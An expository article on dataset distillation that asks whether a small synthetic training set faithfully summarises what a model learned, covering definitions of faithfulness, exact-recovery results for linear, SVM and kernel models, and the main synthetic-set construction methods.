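# Does a small synthetic dataset faithfully summarise what a model learned from its full training set?

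## What it means for a small dataset to summarise a trained model

Dataset distillation methods replace a large training set with a much smaller set of artificial examples. A model trained on the artificial examples should perform about as well as one trained on all the original data. Yu, Liu and Wang (2023), in their review *Dataset Distillation*, note that researchers also call this dataset condensation. They say the practical motives are that large datasets are expensive to store, send and train on, and that raw data brings privacy and copyright problems. If ten or a hundred examples can stand in for many thousands during training, they might also summarise what a model learned from those thousands.

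*Dataset Distillation* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2018) introduced the task using MNIST, a standard image-recognition dataset with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Wang and colleagues compressed these into ten synthetic images, one per digit. Training LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, on those ten alone raised its accuracy on unseen test digits from 12.90% to 93.76%. The same network reaches about 99% when trained on the full set.

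The 94% figure applies only to a network that starts from one particular set of weights. A neural network begins training with random numbers as its weights, and normally each new network gets a fresh draw. Wang and colleagues instead fixed one draw and optimised the ten images for it, so that a single adjustment of the weights, repeated over three passes, would bring that network most of the way to a good classifier. The images look like random noise, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the pixels encoding the starting weights as well as the digits.

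The result was much weaker when each network started from fresh random weights. Networks trained on 100 synthetic images had an average accuracy of 79.5%, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points across 200 networks. Simple baselines did about as well or better. Networks trained on the average image of each digit reached 77.1%. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the most similar stored image, reached 92.2% with 100 cluster centres as its stored images.

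Later methods closed most of this gap. *Data Distillation*, a survey by Sachdeva and McAuley (2023), lists several that reach between 89% and 95% on MNIST with one image per digit, using a somewhat different network. Training on one randomly chosen real image per digit gives 64.9%. So ten images can train a decent digit classifier, though the 2018 experiment showed this only for a network whose starting weights were known in advance.

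### Basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | The labelled examples from which a model learns | 60,000 MNIST digits with their labels |
| Learning algorithm | The procedure that turns a training set into a model, including the network's design, its starting weights and the rule for updating them | LeNet with random starting weights, updated by gradient descent |
| Original model | The model trained on the full training set, whose learning someone wants to summarise | LeNet after training on all 60,000 digits |
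| Synthetic set | A small set of artificial examples, optimised so that training on it imitates training on the full set | The ten images of 2018 |
| Surrogate | A new model trained only on the small set | LeNet after training on those ten images |
| Coreset | A small set of real examples selected from the training set | Ten actual MNIST digits, one of each |
| Images per class (IPC) | The usual measure of a small image set's size | Ten images for ten digits is 1 IPC; 500 images is 50 IPC |
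| Hard label | A label that names one class | "3" |
| Soft label | A label that gives a probability for every class | 80% "3", 15% "8", 5% spread over the rest |
| Teacher | The trained model that produces soft labels | The fully trained LeNet, run on a synthetic image |

*Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) likens the difference between a coreset and a synthetic set to that between k-medoids and k-means clustering. K-medoids represents each cluster by one of its members, while k-means uses an average, which may not be a member. *Dataset Distillation via Drifting* (Cazenavette, Quan and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes dataset distillation as coreset selection without the restriction to real data points.

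That freedom raises accuracy considerably. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cars, frogs and ships, *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories* (Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports accuracies of 46.3% with 1 IPC, 65.3% with 10 IPC and 71.6% with 50 IPC. Ten random real images per class gave 26.0%, and the full training set gave 84.8%. However, a synthetic image need not look like a car or a frog, whereas a coreset consists of ordinary photographs.

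The labels in a synthetic set can also carry a lot of information. Sucholutsky and Schonlau (2019), in *Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation*, note that a handwritten 3 looks a lot like other 3s but also somewhat like an 8, a resemblance that soft labels keep and hard labels discard. They optimised the labels along with the pixels, and ten images then trained a LeNet to 96.13% accuracy, again from fixed starting weights. Five images were enough for almost 92%, even though there are ten digits to tell apart, because an image with a soft label can carry information about several classes.

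Different learning algorithms produce different models from the same 60,000 digits, and Sachdeva and McAuley stress that a synthetic set inherits the biases of the algorithm used to make it. The set therefore summarises what one kind of algorithm learns from the data.

### Two ways to use a synthetic set

One way to test a synthetic set is to run the original model on its images and check whether the model assigns each one to the intended class. Another is to train a surrogate model on the synthetic images and compare it with the original on real test data. A set can do well on one test and poorly on the other.

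In *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested 100 synthetic CIFAR-10 images from each of four distillation methods. A network trained on real photographs correctly classified all the images from two of the methods and roughly 70% to 80% of those from the other two. But a new network trained on one of the two perfectly classified sets correctly classified only 58% of real test photographs.

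Both can be true. A synthetic image that the original model recognises as a frog contains something the model associates with frogs, but it may not contain everything the model associates with them, or enough to reproduce how the model separates frogs from deer. Testing whether the set is sufficient requires training a surrogate on it, so most claims that a set summarises a model rest on this second use. The meaning of such a claim then depends on how one compares the surrogate with the original model.

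### Four meanings of "faithful"

A synthetic set could be a faithful summary of an original model in any of these senses, which run roughly from weak to strong:

1. Equal accuracy: the surrogate classifies the same share of test inputs correctly as the original model does.
2. Equal predictions: the surrogate picks the same class as the original model on each test input, and where the original is wrong, the surrogate makes the same mistake.
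3. Equal response to changed conditions: the two models go on matching when the inputs are unusual or come from a different source, for instance when the digits are blurred, tilted or photographed from house fronts.
4. Human readability: a person who looks at the examples can tell which patterns the original model learned to use.

Research papers mostly measure whether a model trained on the synthetic set matches the test accuracy of one trained on the full dataset, which is how Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues define the task. In 2018, Wang and colleagues had stated a more ambitious aim, a small set that would "approximate the model trained on the original data", but they too used accuracy as their evidence.

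A surrogate can match the original model's accuracy without sharing any of its errors. Suppose that each model classifies 9,500 of 10,000 test digits correctly, an accuracy of 95%. The original model's 500 errors are all fours with an open top, which it reads as nines. The surrogate classifies those fours correctly but misreads 500 sevens with a crossbar as twos. An engineer who studied the surrogate to find the original model's weak spot would collect more sevens instead of more open-topped fours.

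The two models still pick the same class on 9,000 of the 10,000 images, but 90% is the lowest agreement possible for two models that are each right 95% of the time. Raw agreement mostly reflects accuracy, and even two models with independent errors would agree slightly more often. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the chance that two such models are both right or both wrong as mp + (1 − m)(1 − p), where m and p are their accuracies. This comes to 90.5% when both accuracies are 95%.

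*Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares neural networks with human observers, corrects for chance agreement with a measure called error consistency. It subtracts the rate expected by chance from the observed rate at which two classifiers are both right or both wrong, then divides by the largest possible excess over chance. Zero means that the overlap is no more than the accuracies alone would produce, and 1 means that the two classifiers fail on exactly the same items. For the fours and sevens, the result is (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that the measure cannot be high when the two accuracies differ substantially, and that it is undefined when both classifiers are perfect. It also ignores which wrong class each model picks, so two models can score 1 and still make different predictions.

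A model can closely match another's predictions and still be less accurate, unless the match is exact. *Faithful to What?* (2025) describes a linear model built to mimic a neural network that predicts medical insurance costs. The linear model scored 0.92 on the paper's measure of fit to the network, but it predicted the actual costs less accurately than the network did. For classifiers, the rate of disagreement limits this gap, so two models that agree on 97% of test inputs can differ in test accuracy by at most 3 percentage points.

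The formal definitions in the literature fall on both sides of the line between accuracy and predictions. They use a loss, a number that grows as a model's output gets further from the correct label. *Behaviour Distillation* (2024) asks that the surrogate's expected loss, an average over the data, be close to the original model's. An average allows errors to cancel, so the fours and sevens could pass. Sachdeva and McAuley set a much stricter condition, that the two losses differ by at most some small ε for every input x and every label y:

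|loss of original on (x, y) − loss of surrogate on (x, y)| ≤ ε

If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label, as is usual for classifiers, and ε is 0.1, the definition requires the surrogate's probability for any class to be within about 11% of the original model's. The two models must then pick the same class whenever the original model's most probable class is more than about 1.22 times as probable as its second, which is close to requiring equal predictions. But according to the survey, existing methods optimise more tractable substitutes for this condition, and the survey's criteria for judging a method include downstream performance, efficiency and transfer to other learning algorithms. A synthetic set can do well on those criteria without meeting the definition.

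Testing under changed conditions matters because two models can agree on every ordinary test image for different reasons. If every ship in the training photographs is on water, one model might recognise the hull and another the water. Test photographs of the same kind would not reveal this difference, but a photograph of a ship in dry dock would.

Human readability is a separate property because it depends on whether a person can understand the examples, not on how two models compare. A set could pass every comparison between the original model and the surrogate and still look like static, as the ten synthetic digit images from 2018 did. An easily read image, such as a blurred average of all the threes, may also leave out most of what a network uses.

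### Why this matters for interpretability

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained model has learned and how it reaches its outputs. The training data are an obvious place to look, and they are usually far too large. ImageNet-1k, a standard benchmark, has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and nobody will read through them in search of the pattern that a network picked up. A synthetic set at 1 IPC would bring that down to 1,000 pictures. (At 10 IPC it is already 10,000, so "small" in this field does not always mean small enough to inspect.)

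Suppose most training photographs of cows show grass, and the network has come to rely on the grass. If the synthetic cow image were mostly green field, someone inspecting it might notice the problem in seconds. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) reports related results, including distilled images that help to explain why some models are susceptible to spurious correlations, which are cues that appear alongside a class in the training data but aren't part of it. Those images are used to train linear probes, which are linear classifiers on top of a fixed, pre-trained network, so the images summarise how the final classifier uses the network's existing features. Cazenavette and colleagues likewise present their 2026 images as a visualisation tool for interpreting models.

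To draw a conclusion about the network from the green field, the inspector still has to assume that the field is in the picture because it is useful for training, that a surrogate would learn to rely on it, and that the original model relies on it too. Equal accuracy is weak evidence for all three assumptions, and the last is the hardest to establish without comparing the models' predictions and their responses to changed inputs. Wang and colleagues wrote that they wanted to understand the properties of training data "rather than a specific trained model". The claim that a synthetic set explains a particular model goes beyond that aim, and it needs evidence about the model.

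Dataset distillation compresses the training data for a given learning algorithm into a set of examples that a person can look at or a new model can train on. It differs from knowledge distillation, which compresses the model by training a smaller network to reproduce a larger one's outputs, producing a new set of weights.

Knowledge distillation can also help with interpretability. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes methods that distil an opaque network into a simpler student, in one case a linear classifier over named concepts, and then derive the explanation from the student's structure. In practice, dataset distillation also uses knowledge distillation when a teacher supplies the soft labels for a synthetic set. The surrogate then learns partly from the teacher's outputs, and the images alone do not reveal that influence.

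## Cases where a few points reproduce the model exactly

For a few simple kinds of model, a synthetic set can reproduce the original model exactly. The surrogate trained on it ends up with the same weights, so it makes the same prediction on every input. It therefore has the same accuracy and responds in the same way when inputs change. The synthetic points may still be hard for a person to interpret, as a small linear regression shows.

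### A regression worked by hand

Take three real data points, (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 4), where the first number is the input x and the second is the target y. Linear regression fits a line y = b + mx by choosing the intercept b and the slope m that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. To treat the intercept like any other weight, give every input an extra feature that always equals 1. The inputs then form a matrix X with the rows (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the targets form a column y. The best weights w = (b, m) solve

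XᵀX w = Xᵀy

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. For these points the equation becomes 3b + 3m = 7 and 3b + 5m = 10, which gives an intercept of 0.833 and a slope of 1.5.

The data enter this equation only through XᵀX and Xᵀy. Any other dataset with the same XᵀX and the same Xᵀy therefore gives the same line, and two synthetic rows are enough:

| | Constant feature | x | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
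| Real row | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Real row | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Real row | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Synthetic row | 1.732 | 1.732 | 4.041 |
| Synthetic row | 0 | 1.414 | 2.121 |

Neither synthetic row could have come from the real data. The constant feature is 1 in every real row, but it is 0 in the second synthetic row, so that row does not correspond to any point on the graph. It constrains only the slope m, requiring 1.414 × m = 2.121, so m = 1.5.

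Infinitely many other pairs work equally well, because rotating the two rows and their targets together by any angle leaves XᵀX and Xᵀy unchanged. For example, a rotation by 45 degrees gives (1.225, 2.225) with target 4.358 and (−1.225, −0.225) with target −1.358. The 0 in the original second row therefore has no meaning, since it comes from an arbitrary choice of angle.

Any two points on the line are enough to reproduce it, such as x = 0 with target 0.833 and x = 2 with target 3.833. Matching XᵀX and Xᵀy matters when the training procedure changes. Ridge regression, for example, adds a penalty on large weights. If the penalty is b² + m², the three real points and the two synthetic rows in the table both give an intercept of 0.8 and a slope of 1.267, but the two points on the line give 0.727 and 1.242. Izzo and Zou (2023), in *A Theoretical Study of Dataset Distillation*, prove that for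 linear regression there is a synthetic set, whose size does not depend on the number of original points, that gives the same model as the full data under any penalty that does not depend on the data. Adding the same new data to both sets also preserves the match.

The two synthetic rows don't preserve how well the line fitted the real data. The line misses the real points by 0.167, 0.333 and 0.167, but it passes through both synthetic rows exactly. Adding a third row of zeros with target 0.408 would restore the original sum of squared errors without moving the line. *Algorithmic Guarantees for Distilling Supervised and Offline RL Datasets* (2026) gives an algorithm to preserve errors approximately. It builds a synthetic set on which every linear model with bounded weights has about the same mean squared error as on the real data. For inputs with d features, the algorithm compares the real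 and synthetic errors of roughly d² randomly sampled linear models, without training any.

An exact summary needs more points if they must all come from the real data. For least squares with d features, *Introduction to Coresets* (2019) gives a construction that keeps and weights (d + 1)² + 1 of the original points. It uses Carathéodory's theorem, as does *Fast and Accurate Least-Mean-Squares Solvers* (2019). The theorem states that any weighted average of points in D-dimensional space is also a weighted average of at most D + 1 of them. Each data point contributes (d + 1)² products of its features and target to the totals in XᵀX and Xᵀy, so (d + 1)² + 1 weighted points are enough to reproduce those totals. For MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, a synthetic set needs only 784 rows, while the formula for real points gives 616,226, about ten times as many as the dataset contains.

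### One point that stores the answer

The example needs only one point if the surrogate's training procedure is known in advance. The point's input is the fitted weights, (0.833, 1.5), and its target is their squared length, 0.833² + 1.5² = 2.944. The surrogate is a linear model that starts with both weights at zero and is trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With only one data point, that direction is always a multiple of the point's input, so the weights move along the straight line from zero through (0.833, 1.5). They stop at exactly (0.833, 1.5), where the prediction equals the target.

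This depends on starting from zero, because many other weights also fit the single point perfectly, including an intercept of 3.533 with a slope of 0. If training starts with an intercept of 1 and a slope of 0 instead, it ends with an intercept of 1.597 and a slope of 1.075, which is a different line.

In 2018, Wang and colleagues studied a linear regression trained with one step of gradient descent. They showed that a synthetic set can bring the model to the best fit, whatever its starting weights, only if the set has at least as many rows as there are features. Their example of such a set has one row per feature. Each row is zero except at its own feature, and its target is proportional to that feature's fitted weight.

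That set is a list of the model's weights in the form of a dataset, and the one-point version puts the same numbers in the input instead of the targets. In both cases, someone has to fit the original model first and then copy the result into the data. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) studies this as a teaching problem, in which a teacher who knows the target model and the learner's algorithm constructs the smallest training set that leads the learner to that model. The set can be tiny because the teacher already knows the target model when choosing the examples.

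A set of points can therefore reproduce a model exactly without explaining it. This hardly matters with two weights, since anyone can read 0.833 and 1.5 off the data point as easily as off the model. But a linear model with a million weights would produce a data point with a million numbers, which would be no easier for a person to understand than the model.

### Support vectors

A support vector machine (SVM) can be reproduced exactly from a subset of its real training examples, called the support vectors. A linear SVM places the boundary between two classes so that the gap between it and the nearest examples is as wide as possible. Suppose one class contains the numbers 0, 1 and 2 and the other contains 4, 5 and 7. The boundary goes at 3, halfway between the support vectors 2 and 4. Retraining on those two examples alone puts the boundary at 3 again, whereas deleting the 4 from the full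 set would move it to 3.5.

The same holds in higher dimensions. Wang and colleagues note that the solution of an SVM is a weighted sum of a subset of the training examples. Training an SVM finds the smallest weights that keep every example on the correct side of the gap. Examples well clear of the gap do not constrain the solution, and because the problem has a single optimum, removing them leaves it unchanged. The argument extends to SVMs that allow some errors if the subset keeps every example that is misclassified or inside the gap and the penalty for each error stays the same. *Near-optimal Coresets For Least-Squares Regression* (2012) compares support vectors to small subsets of real data that give a nearly optimal regression.

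Support vectors have an advantage over the synthetic rows above, because each is a real example whose removal can change the model. However, they are the borderline cases. In an SVM that separates handwritten threes from eights, they would include the threes that are hardest to separate from eights. A person who saw only those would get a poor idea of an ordinary three and would still have to guess which strokes the classifier relies on. There may also be many support vectors. Wang and colleagues point out that methods of this kind need many more examples per class than their synthetic sets do.

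If the examples may be artificial, the choice of examples is arbitrary again. The numbers 2.9 and 3.1, with opposite labels, also put the boundary at 3. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* uses this construction to point out that two examples at equal distances on either side of a boundary can teach it, however small the distance.

### How many points other models need

The number of points needed for exact recovery ranges from one to the size of the original dataset. It depends on the type of model and on whether the synthetic set has to work for one training procedure or several.

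Izzo and Zou prove that one synthetic point is enough to exactly reproduce a generalised linear model, which predicts by applying a fixed function to a weighted sum of the features. Logistic regression, a standard classifier, is one such model. For linear regression, a single synthetic set can work under every penalty, but they prove that no such set exists for logistic regression.

Chen, Huang and Weng (2024), in *Provable and Efficient Dataset Distillation for Kernel Ridge Regression*, study ridge regression used as a classifier, with one output for each of k classes. They show that k synthetic points are enough to recover the original weights exactly and that fewer are not enough in general. When the surrogate trains without a penalty, and the original weight matrix W has full rank, the k synthetic inputs are

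X_S = W⁺ Y_S

where Y_S contains the chosen labels and W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix is not square. With a single output and a label equal to the squared length of the weights, this formula gives back the one-point construction. Ten such images for MNIST are therefore a recoding of the linear classifier's weights.

When a set has more points than classes, infinitely many sets reproduce the model exactly, so Chen and colleagues can choose how the images look. For a linear classifier of MNIST digits with 50 images per class, they made one set by starting from real digits and finding the closest exact set, and another by starting from random noise. The first set looks like digits and the second like static, but both recover the same classifier. In a separate test on a small two-layer network, noise-like images recovered the original model's accuracy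 of 93.87%. The digit-like images look that way because the method kept them close to real digits, so they don't show that the model learned to look for digit shapes.

Chen and colleagues also prove that infinitely many training sets would have produced the same weights. They present this as a privacy guarantee, since nobody can recover the original images from a noise-generated set. The result also means that such a set summarises the model's weights and contains no further information about the training data.

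These results extend to kernel ridge regression, which uses a fixed, usually non-linear rule to convert each input into a list of p features and then fits a ridge regression to the features. Theorists use it as a stand-in for neural networks because training an infinitely wide network is equivalent to kernel ridge regression with a particular kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. One point per class is still enough if every possible list of features corresponds to some input. This is true, for example, of the hidden layers of a network that never grow wider than the input, if their weight matrices have full rank and their activation function can take any value.

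Chen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, using a randomly initialised hidden layer as the fixed rule. The original model had 47.86% accuracy, and the surrogate trained on one image per class had 47.87%, a difference they attribute to numerical error. Both accuracies are low because only the model's last layer learns. Chen and colleagues leave networks whose features also change during training to future work.

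Recovery is harder when some lists of features correspond to no input. One point per class is then generally too few, and the smallest sufficient number for deep non-linear networks is still unknown. One can instead fix the synthetic inputs and solve for their labels. *On the Size and Approximation Error of Distilled Sets* (Maalouf, Tukan and colleagues, 2023) does this for random Fourier features, a finite list of randomly chosen waves that approximates certain kernels. With p features it uses p + 1 synthetic points, which gives p equations in p + 1 unknown labels. The inputs can be almost anything, so the information about the trained model is in the labels. The recovery is exact for the model built on the random features but only approximate for the kernel model. On the training inputs, the mean squared difference from the original kernel model's predictions is at most 8λ, where λ is the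 strength of the ridge penalty.

For the Gaussian kernel, exact recovery can require as many points as the original dataset. The trained model is a weighted sum of bell-shaped bumps, one centred on each training point. If all the weights are nonzero, no sum of fewer such bumps equals the model. Izzo and Zou prove that distillation is impossible in general for kernel regression, even to recover a single model.

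| Model | Points for exact recovery | On MNIST | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised linear model, one output | 1 | Not applicable | Izzo and Zou |
| Linear ridge regression, every penalty at once | d, the number of input features | 784 | Izzo and Zou |
| Linear ridge regression, one fixed model | k, the number of classes | 10 | Chen and colleagues |
| Kernel ridge regression, every feature list reachable | k | 10 | Chen and colleagues |
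| Random Fourier features, arbitrary synthetic inputs | p + 1, where p is the number of features | Depends on p | Maalouf and colleagues |
| Gaussian-kernel regression | n, the number of training points | 60,000 | Izzo and Zou |

Most of these results rely on squared error, for which the best weights have an explicit formula. Classifiers more often use cross-entropy, the negative-logarithm loss mentioned earlier, or the hinge loss of SVMs. For those losses, *Generalized Kernel Inducing Points by Duality Gap for Dataset Distillation* (2025) gives only a bound on the distance between the surrogate's weights and the original model's.

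### A task that depends on only a few directions

*Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations from Gradient-Based Learning of Non-Linear Tasks* (Kinoshita, Nishikawa and Toyoizumi, 2026) analyses a small network that learns its own features, a case that none of the exact results above covers. Its guarantee is weaker than those results because it limits the surrogate's error on new inputs without requiring the surrogate's weights to match the original model's. But the analysis also shows what the synthetic points contain.

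They study what statisticians call a multi-index model. Each input x is a list of d numbers, but the output depends only on r weighted sums of them:

y = σ*(⟨β₁, x⟩, …, ⟨βᵣ, x⟩) + noise

Each β is a direction in the input space, ⟨β, x⟩ is the corresponding weighted sum, and σ* is a polynomial that combines the sums. For example, a medical score might use 100 blood measurements but depend only on two weighted sums of them, so d = 100 and r = 2. To learn the task, a network has to find the directions β and then the shape of σ*.

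Kinoshita and colleagues suspect that something similar explains why some image sets are easier to distil than others. They cite estimates that MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 have about 13, 19 and 26 intrinsic dimensions, meaning independent ways in which their images vary. Networks trained on 500 synthetic images reach roughly 98%, 82% and 54% accuracy respectively. Accuracy falls as the number of dimensions rises, which fits the idea, but the evidence is weak because there are only three datasets and they differ in many other ways.

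Each of the network's L hidden units computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero. The last layer combines the L results into one output. Training has two phases. The first takes a single gradient step on the hidden units' weights, and the second freezes those weights and fits the last layer by ridge regression. Kinoshita and colleagues make a separate synthetic set for each phase, and the surrogate trains on the two sets in that order.

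The first phase adjusts the synthetic inputs so that their gradient points the same way as the gradient from the real data. Before this, preprocessing subtracts from the targets their average and any part that is a weighted sum of the inputs. The strongest remaining signal in the real gradient involves a matrix H, which contains the average second derivatives of the target function and so describes its curvature. The function curves only along the β directions, because moving x in any other direction leaves the output unchanged. Multiplying a vector by H therefore removes every part of it outside those directions.

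The synthetic points start as random vectors. The adjustment averages over many randomly initialised networks, which cancels most of the effects specific to any one network. A point that started at x̃ then becomes a multiple of Hx̃, plus smaller terms (Theorem 4.1 in the paper). In effect, the method projects the point onto the directions that matter for the task.

About r² such points are enough for the hidden units, and one can be enough when r = 1. The second phase only has to preserve the L weights of the last layer. Kinoshita and colleagues observe that one could store those weights directly, and their second synthetic set does much the same by encoding them in its labels. The total memory is of order r²d + L, compared with Ld for the whole network. With d = 1,000, r = 3 and L = 10,000, that is 19,000 numbers compared with 10 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

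The first-phase points are more informative than the constructions described earlier. When r = 1, the single point is approximately a multiple of β, so a person could read from it which inputs matter and in what proportions, but not whether the output rises, falls or oscillates along that direction. When r is larger, each point is a mixture of the β directions that depends on where the point started. Together the points identify the relevant directions, but a single point can't be interpreted on its own.

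Kinoshita and colleagues illustrated the theory with a simulation in which d = 10, r = 1 and L = 100. The target was a noiseless fourth-degree polynomial of one weighted sum, and the first-phase set contained one point. With enough training data and random initialisations, the surrogate's error came close to that of ordinary training on the full data. Replacing the synthetic points with random real ones gave much worse results. They then used the same first-phase point to prepare networks for a different function of the same weighted sum. Even from new random starting weights, these networks learned the function when only the last layer was fitted to a few new examples. The first-phase point therefore contained information about the task that was useful beyond the original network, which fits with experiments suggesting that synthetic sets mainly record early training.

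The theorems apply only when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, the network has two layers, and the average curvature H reveals all r directions. The new function in the simulation fails the last condition because its average curvature is zero, so the method could not have found the direction from that function's data alone. The full guarantee also assumes retraining from one fixed reference initialisation. The memory count leaves out the space needed to store that initialisation, which is small only if the starting weights have a simple structure. *Utility Boundary of Dataset Distillation* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that covering a wider variety of training procedures takes more synthetic examples.

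The theorem also requires a very large amount of real data. Even when r = 1, the number of training examples needed is of order d⁴, whereas an earlier analysis of ordinary training on such tasks required about d² at a fixed error. For inputs the size of an MNIST digit, d⁴ is about 380 billion. Kinoshita and colleagues expect that better proofs could lower the exponent, and they say the extra computation appears to be necessary to obtain such a compact set.

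## How a small synthetic set is made, and what each method tries to preserve

A deep network's trained weights have no explicit formula, so researchers can't solve for the synthetic points directly as they can in the linear examples. Instead, they choose an objective, a number that measures how badly the synthetic images imitate the real data, and this choice determines what the finished set preserves. They start from random noise or a few real images, compute how a small change to each pixel would alter the objective, adjust the pixels to lower it, and repeat this thousands of times.

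In the formulas below, T is the full training set, S is the synthetic set, θ stands for a network's weights, and ℓ(T, θ) is the network's average loss on T. The gradient ∇ℓ lists how quickly the loss changes with each weight.

### Performance matching

The original method, which Wang and colleagues published in 2018, trains a network on the synthetic set and then minimises its loss on real data. With a single training step of size η from starting weights θ₀, the problem is:

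θ₁ = θ₀ − η ∇ℓ(S, θ₀)

minimise ℓ(T, θ₁) over S and η

In each round, the algorithm takes a batch of real images and several random draws of θ₀. For each draw, it trains the network for one step on S and measures the loss on the real batch. The new weights θ₁ depend on the pixels in S, so the chain rule gives the effect of every pixel on that loss. The algorithm then adjusts the pixels and the step size η but keeps the class labels fixed.

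With more training steps, the algorithm has to differentiate back through all of them, which takes a lot of memory and computation. Some later methods avoid this by replacing the network with kernel ridge regression, whose best weights have a formula. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) still gives this two-level problem as a standard definition of the task, and describes the matching methods below as practical alternatives.

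Performance matching preserves low loss on correctly labelled data. Its objective does not include the original model, and Wang and colleagues note that their method does not need a target model. Someone could therefore make a synthetic set without training the model it is supposed to summarise. If that model classifies an open-topped four as a nine, the objective still pushes the surrogate towards the correct label, four.

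A synthetic set can train a network to make mistakes if the set is optimised to do so. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this with a data-poisoning attack, in which a single training step on synthetic images made a network misclassify one category.

### Gradient matching

Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen introduced gradient matching in 2021. It compares the training steps that the two datasets produce instead of the final loss. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *On Divergence Measures for Bayesian Pseudocoresets*, write the objective as a sum over steps t, averaged over random starting weights:

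minimise Σₜ D(∇ℓ(T, θₜ), ∇ℓ(S, θₜ))

Here θₜ is the network after t steps of training on S. The distance D is based on the angle between the gradients and ignores their lengths. *Can pre-trained models assist in dataset distillation?* (2023) describes it as a sum of cosine distances, one for each output node in each layer. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradients for real and synthetic images of the same class and changes the synthetic pixels to bring the two gradients closer together. It then trains the network a little on the updated synthetic set and repeats the comparison at the new weights.

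*Delving into Effective Gradient Matching for Dataset Condensation* (2022) justifies matching gradients on the grounds that gradient-based training then follows the same path on both sets. In the previous section's regression, the squared-error gradient is proportional to XᵀXw − Xᵀy, so the two synthetic rows that preserve XᵀX and Xᵀy give the same gradient as the three real points at every w. Perfect gradient matching is a stricter condition than reaching the same final model. Two points on the fitted line lead to the same model as the real points, but their gradient has a slightly different direction when both weights are zero.

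For deep networks, the match is only approximate. Cazenavette and colleagues point out that small errors in single steps can accumulate over many steps of training on the set.

Gradient matching can also be interpreted in terms of features, the numbers that a network's inner layers compute from an image. *Dataset Condensation via Efficient Synthetic-Data Parameterization* (2022) shows that gradient matching resembles matching average local features, with more weight on the features that affect the loss most. The paper conjectures that this explains why gradient matching outperforms plain feature matching.

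### Distribution matching

Plain feature matching, usually called distribution matching, involves no training at all. Yang and colleagues describe the version by Zhao and Bilen, which passes real and synthetic images of each class through convolutional networks with random weights and takes the features from the layer before the output:

minimise D(features of S, features of T)

D is the maximum mean discrepancy, which in its simplest form is the distance between the average features of the two sets. Using fresh random networks keeps the images from fitting one particular set of features. The resulting set preserves each class's average position in the feature spaces of untrained networks, but it contains no information about which features a trained model came to rely on.

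*Beyond Dataset Distillation* (2026) argues that all dataset distillation amounts to matching distributions. The argument depends on the assumption that a model memorises the synthetic examples and recognises real ones by how close they are to those it memorised. If so, the synthetic set that lets the model recognise the most real examples is the one whose distribution is closest to the real data. Even on this account, the synthetic set is chosen to maximise correct recognition.

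### Trajectory matching

In their 2022 method, Cazenavette and colleagues compare weights after many training steps. They first train a large number of networks on the full real dataset and save each network's weights after every epoch, meaning every pass through the data. One iteration of the search then goes as follows:

1. Choose one of the saved training runs and a random starting epoch, up to a preset limit.
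2. Copy the saved weights from that epoch, θ_start, into a new network.
3. Train the new network for N steps on the synthetic images, which gives weights θ_syn.
4. Look up the weights that the saved run reached M steps after θ_start, where M is much larger than N. Call these θ_real.
5. Compute the normalised distance between the two results.
6. Differentiate this distance back through all N steps, and adjust the synthetic pixels and the learning rate to reduce it.

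The normalised distance in step 5 is

L = ‖θ_syn − θ_real‖² / ‖θ_start − θ_real‖²

Suppose a network has only two weights, which start at (0, 0), and real training takes them to (3, 4), a squared distance of 25. If training on the synthetic images takes them to (3, 3), the remaining squared distance is 1, so L is 1/25, or 0.04. If the synthetic images did not move the weights at all, L would be 1. Dividing by the squared distance covered in real training keeps the signal strong in later epochs, when the weights move less. The limit in step 1 excludes the last part of training, which Cazenavette and colleagues consider less informative because the weights barely change.

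Trajectory matching uses many models trained on the real data. The synthetic images have to match all the saved training runs, so they don't represent any one original model.

### Linear gradient matching for pre-trained networks

In 2025, *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* adapted gradient matching to linear probes. If φ is the pre-trained network, used as a fixed feature extractor, and W is the probe's weight matrix, the two losses are

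ℓ_real = CE(Wφ(X_real), Y_real) and ℓ_syn = CE(Wφ(X_syn), Y_syn)

where CE is cross-entropy, X stands for the images and Y for their labels. The objective is the cosine distance between the two gradients with respect to W:

L = 1 − cos(∂ℓ_real/∂W, ∂ℓ_syn/∂W)

Each step draws a new random W, computes L, and backpropagates it through the probe and the feature extractor to the pixels. The search runs for 5,000 steps, so in effect it averages over thousands of random probes.

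For a linear probe, the gradient for a class is an average of the images' features, each weighted by the difference between the predicted probability of that class and its correct value. The synthetic images therefore preserve weighted averages of features. If L were zero for every W, both gradients would vanish at the same probes, and full training on either set would lead to the same predictions. One image per class usually can't achieve this, because a probe can keep reducing its training loss on so few images indefinitely, whereas the loss on a large dataset with overlapping classes has a minimum.

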